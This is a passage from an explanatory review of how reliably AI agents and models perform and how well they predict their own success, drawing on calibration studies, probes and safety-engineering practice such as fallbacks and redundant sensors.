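| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, kinds of action, order of actions and cost |
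| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines them |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

The agents worked on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times and, after each attempt, rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

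Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The agents usually handled failing tools and changed formats well, but several became less accurate when the researchers reworded the instructions. The agents also often failed tasks they had completed in another run.

Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, meaning that the newer agents' confidence ratings were closer to their average success rate. Discrimination, the ability to identify which tasks they had failed, did not improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. Rabanser and colleagues note that such an agent's confidence is accurate on average but gives users no warning about particular tasks.

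The results on τ-bench are harder to interpret. The paper reports that discrimination generally improved there. But for most models, withholding the least confident results would have raised accuracy no more than withholding results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. Discrimination may have improved from a very low level without becoming useful. The sample is also small. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs produces only 26 failures in 130 runs, and many of these may come from the same few tasks.

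The overall predictability score should also be read with care, because it is based only on the Brier score:

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure

An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence scores 0.84, while one that succeeds on 95% and always reports 95% scores 0.95. Neither agent's reported confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures, so the score can rise with accuracy alone.

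These ratings also come after the agent has finished. A low rating can prompt a person to check an answer before using it, but preventing an action such as a wrong refund requires a warning before the agent acts.

### Predicting success before the answer

The simplest way to get an earlier warning is to ask the model to estimate its chance of success before it starts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) did this for 1,140 Python programming tasks. Every model tested overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

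*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' probability estimates for individual cases were typically poorly calibrated, but that in many tasks the models were more accurate on cases where their estimates were more extreme. A developer could therefore have the model withhold an answer when its estimate is middling. Models' ratings of their own skill at a whole task were much less reliable.

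Researchers can also predict a model's success from its internal numbers, using a linear probe that multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They choose the weights using questions that the model has already got right or wrong. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) applied probes after a model had read a question but before it had written anything. They tested three families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia predicted success on other kinds of factual question better than the models' stated confidence did. The probes did worse on questions that required mathematical reasoning.

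Probes can work for mathematics if they are trained on mathematics questions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on mathematics and programming questions and used their predictions to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. The two studies suggest that a probe is most useful when developers have labelled questions like those users will ask. Probes are least tested on new kinds of questions, where a warning would be most valuable.

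These signals may reflect the question more than the model. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict which questions each of them would get right. Without seeing the answers, the two models were about equally good at predicting Qwen's success, and about equally good at predicting Llama's. A model with private access to its own chance of success should have predicted its own results better than the other model did. A developer could therefore use one model to warn about another's errors, but the warning model might miss errors that it would make itself.

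### When no warning can be trusted

Engineers who can't rely on a warning can narrow the system's operational domain or change what happens when it fails. In the traditional process Dietterich describes, engineers define the domain, divide it into scenarios, list the hazards in each, and estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. They then design the system to keep the risk at a level society accepts.

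Restricting a system to safe conditions requires a description of the dangerous ones that someone or something can check during use. Suppose that the clinic where 20% of photographs are dim adds a light sensor, which rejects 90% of the dim ones. The classifier's failure rate falls from 8.5% to about 1.6% on the photographs that the sensor accepts, but the clinic has to retake 18% of its photographs. The sensor does nothing about failure regions that developers haven't found. Conditions can also change partway through a task, as when snow starts to fall on a car restricted to dry weather. General-purpose AI is harder to restrict because, as Dietterich notes, it has no defined domain except in narrow applications.

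Another option is a fallback, such as a safe mode or a person who takes over. A fallback needs a trigger, enough time to respond, and a safe alternative. Driver assistance systems can hand control to the driver, so the car industry's standard accepts lower reliability from them. Lohn points out that relying on a person to take over becomes less useful as automation increases. A car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger, and some cyber defences act too fast for anyone to intervene. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish AI agents whose work a person approves from those that act alone. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful coding assistant but unacceptable as an unattended customer service agent.

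Human reviewers can also run out of time. If a clinic's doctors can check 500 of every 10,000 photographs, and new camera software makes 2,000 of them dim, there could be more cases to review than the doctors can handle just when the classifier is least reliable. The clinic would then need spare reviewers or have to stop accepting photographs. The flagged photographs may also be harder than average for doctors to judge, so their usual accuracy could overstate how well they would do.

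Redundant components let a system tolerate the failure of one part. A car that detects that its camera may be unreliable can rely more on radar or on lidar, which measures distance with lasers. According to Lohn, the car industry's standard lets engineers meet its strictest level, about one failure in 100 million hours, with two components that each meet a level of about one in 10 million. If the components failed independently, both would fail in the same hour only about once in 10¹⁴ hours, so the rule allows for some failures to coincide. But the pair would miss its target if the second component failed in more than a tenth of the hours in which the first did. This could happen if heavy fog affected both sensors or if both relied on similar neural networks.

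The components also have to fail in a way that the system can detect. If the camera reports a clear road and the radar reports an obstacle, the car can detect that one of them is wrong but not which one. The designers need a third source of information or an action that is safe whichever sensor is wrong. Slowing down is safe on an empty street but may cause a crash on a busy motorway, so the safe action depends on the driving conditions.
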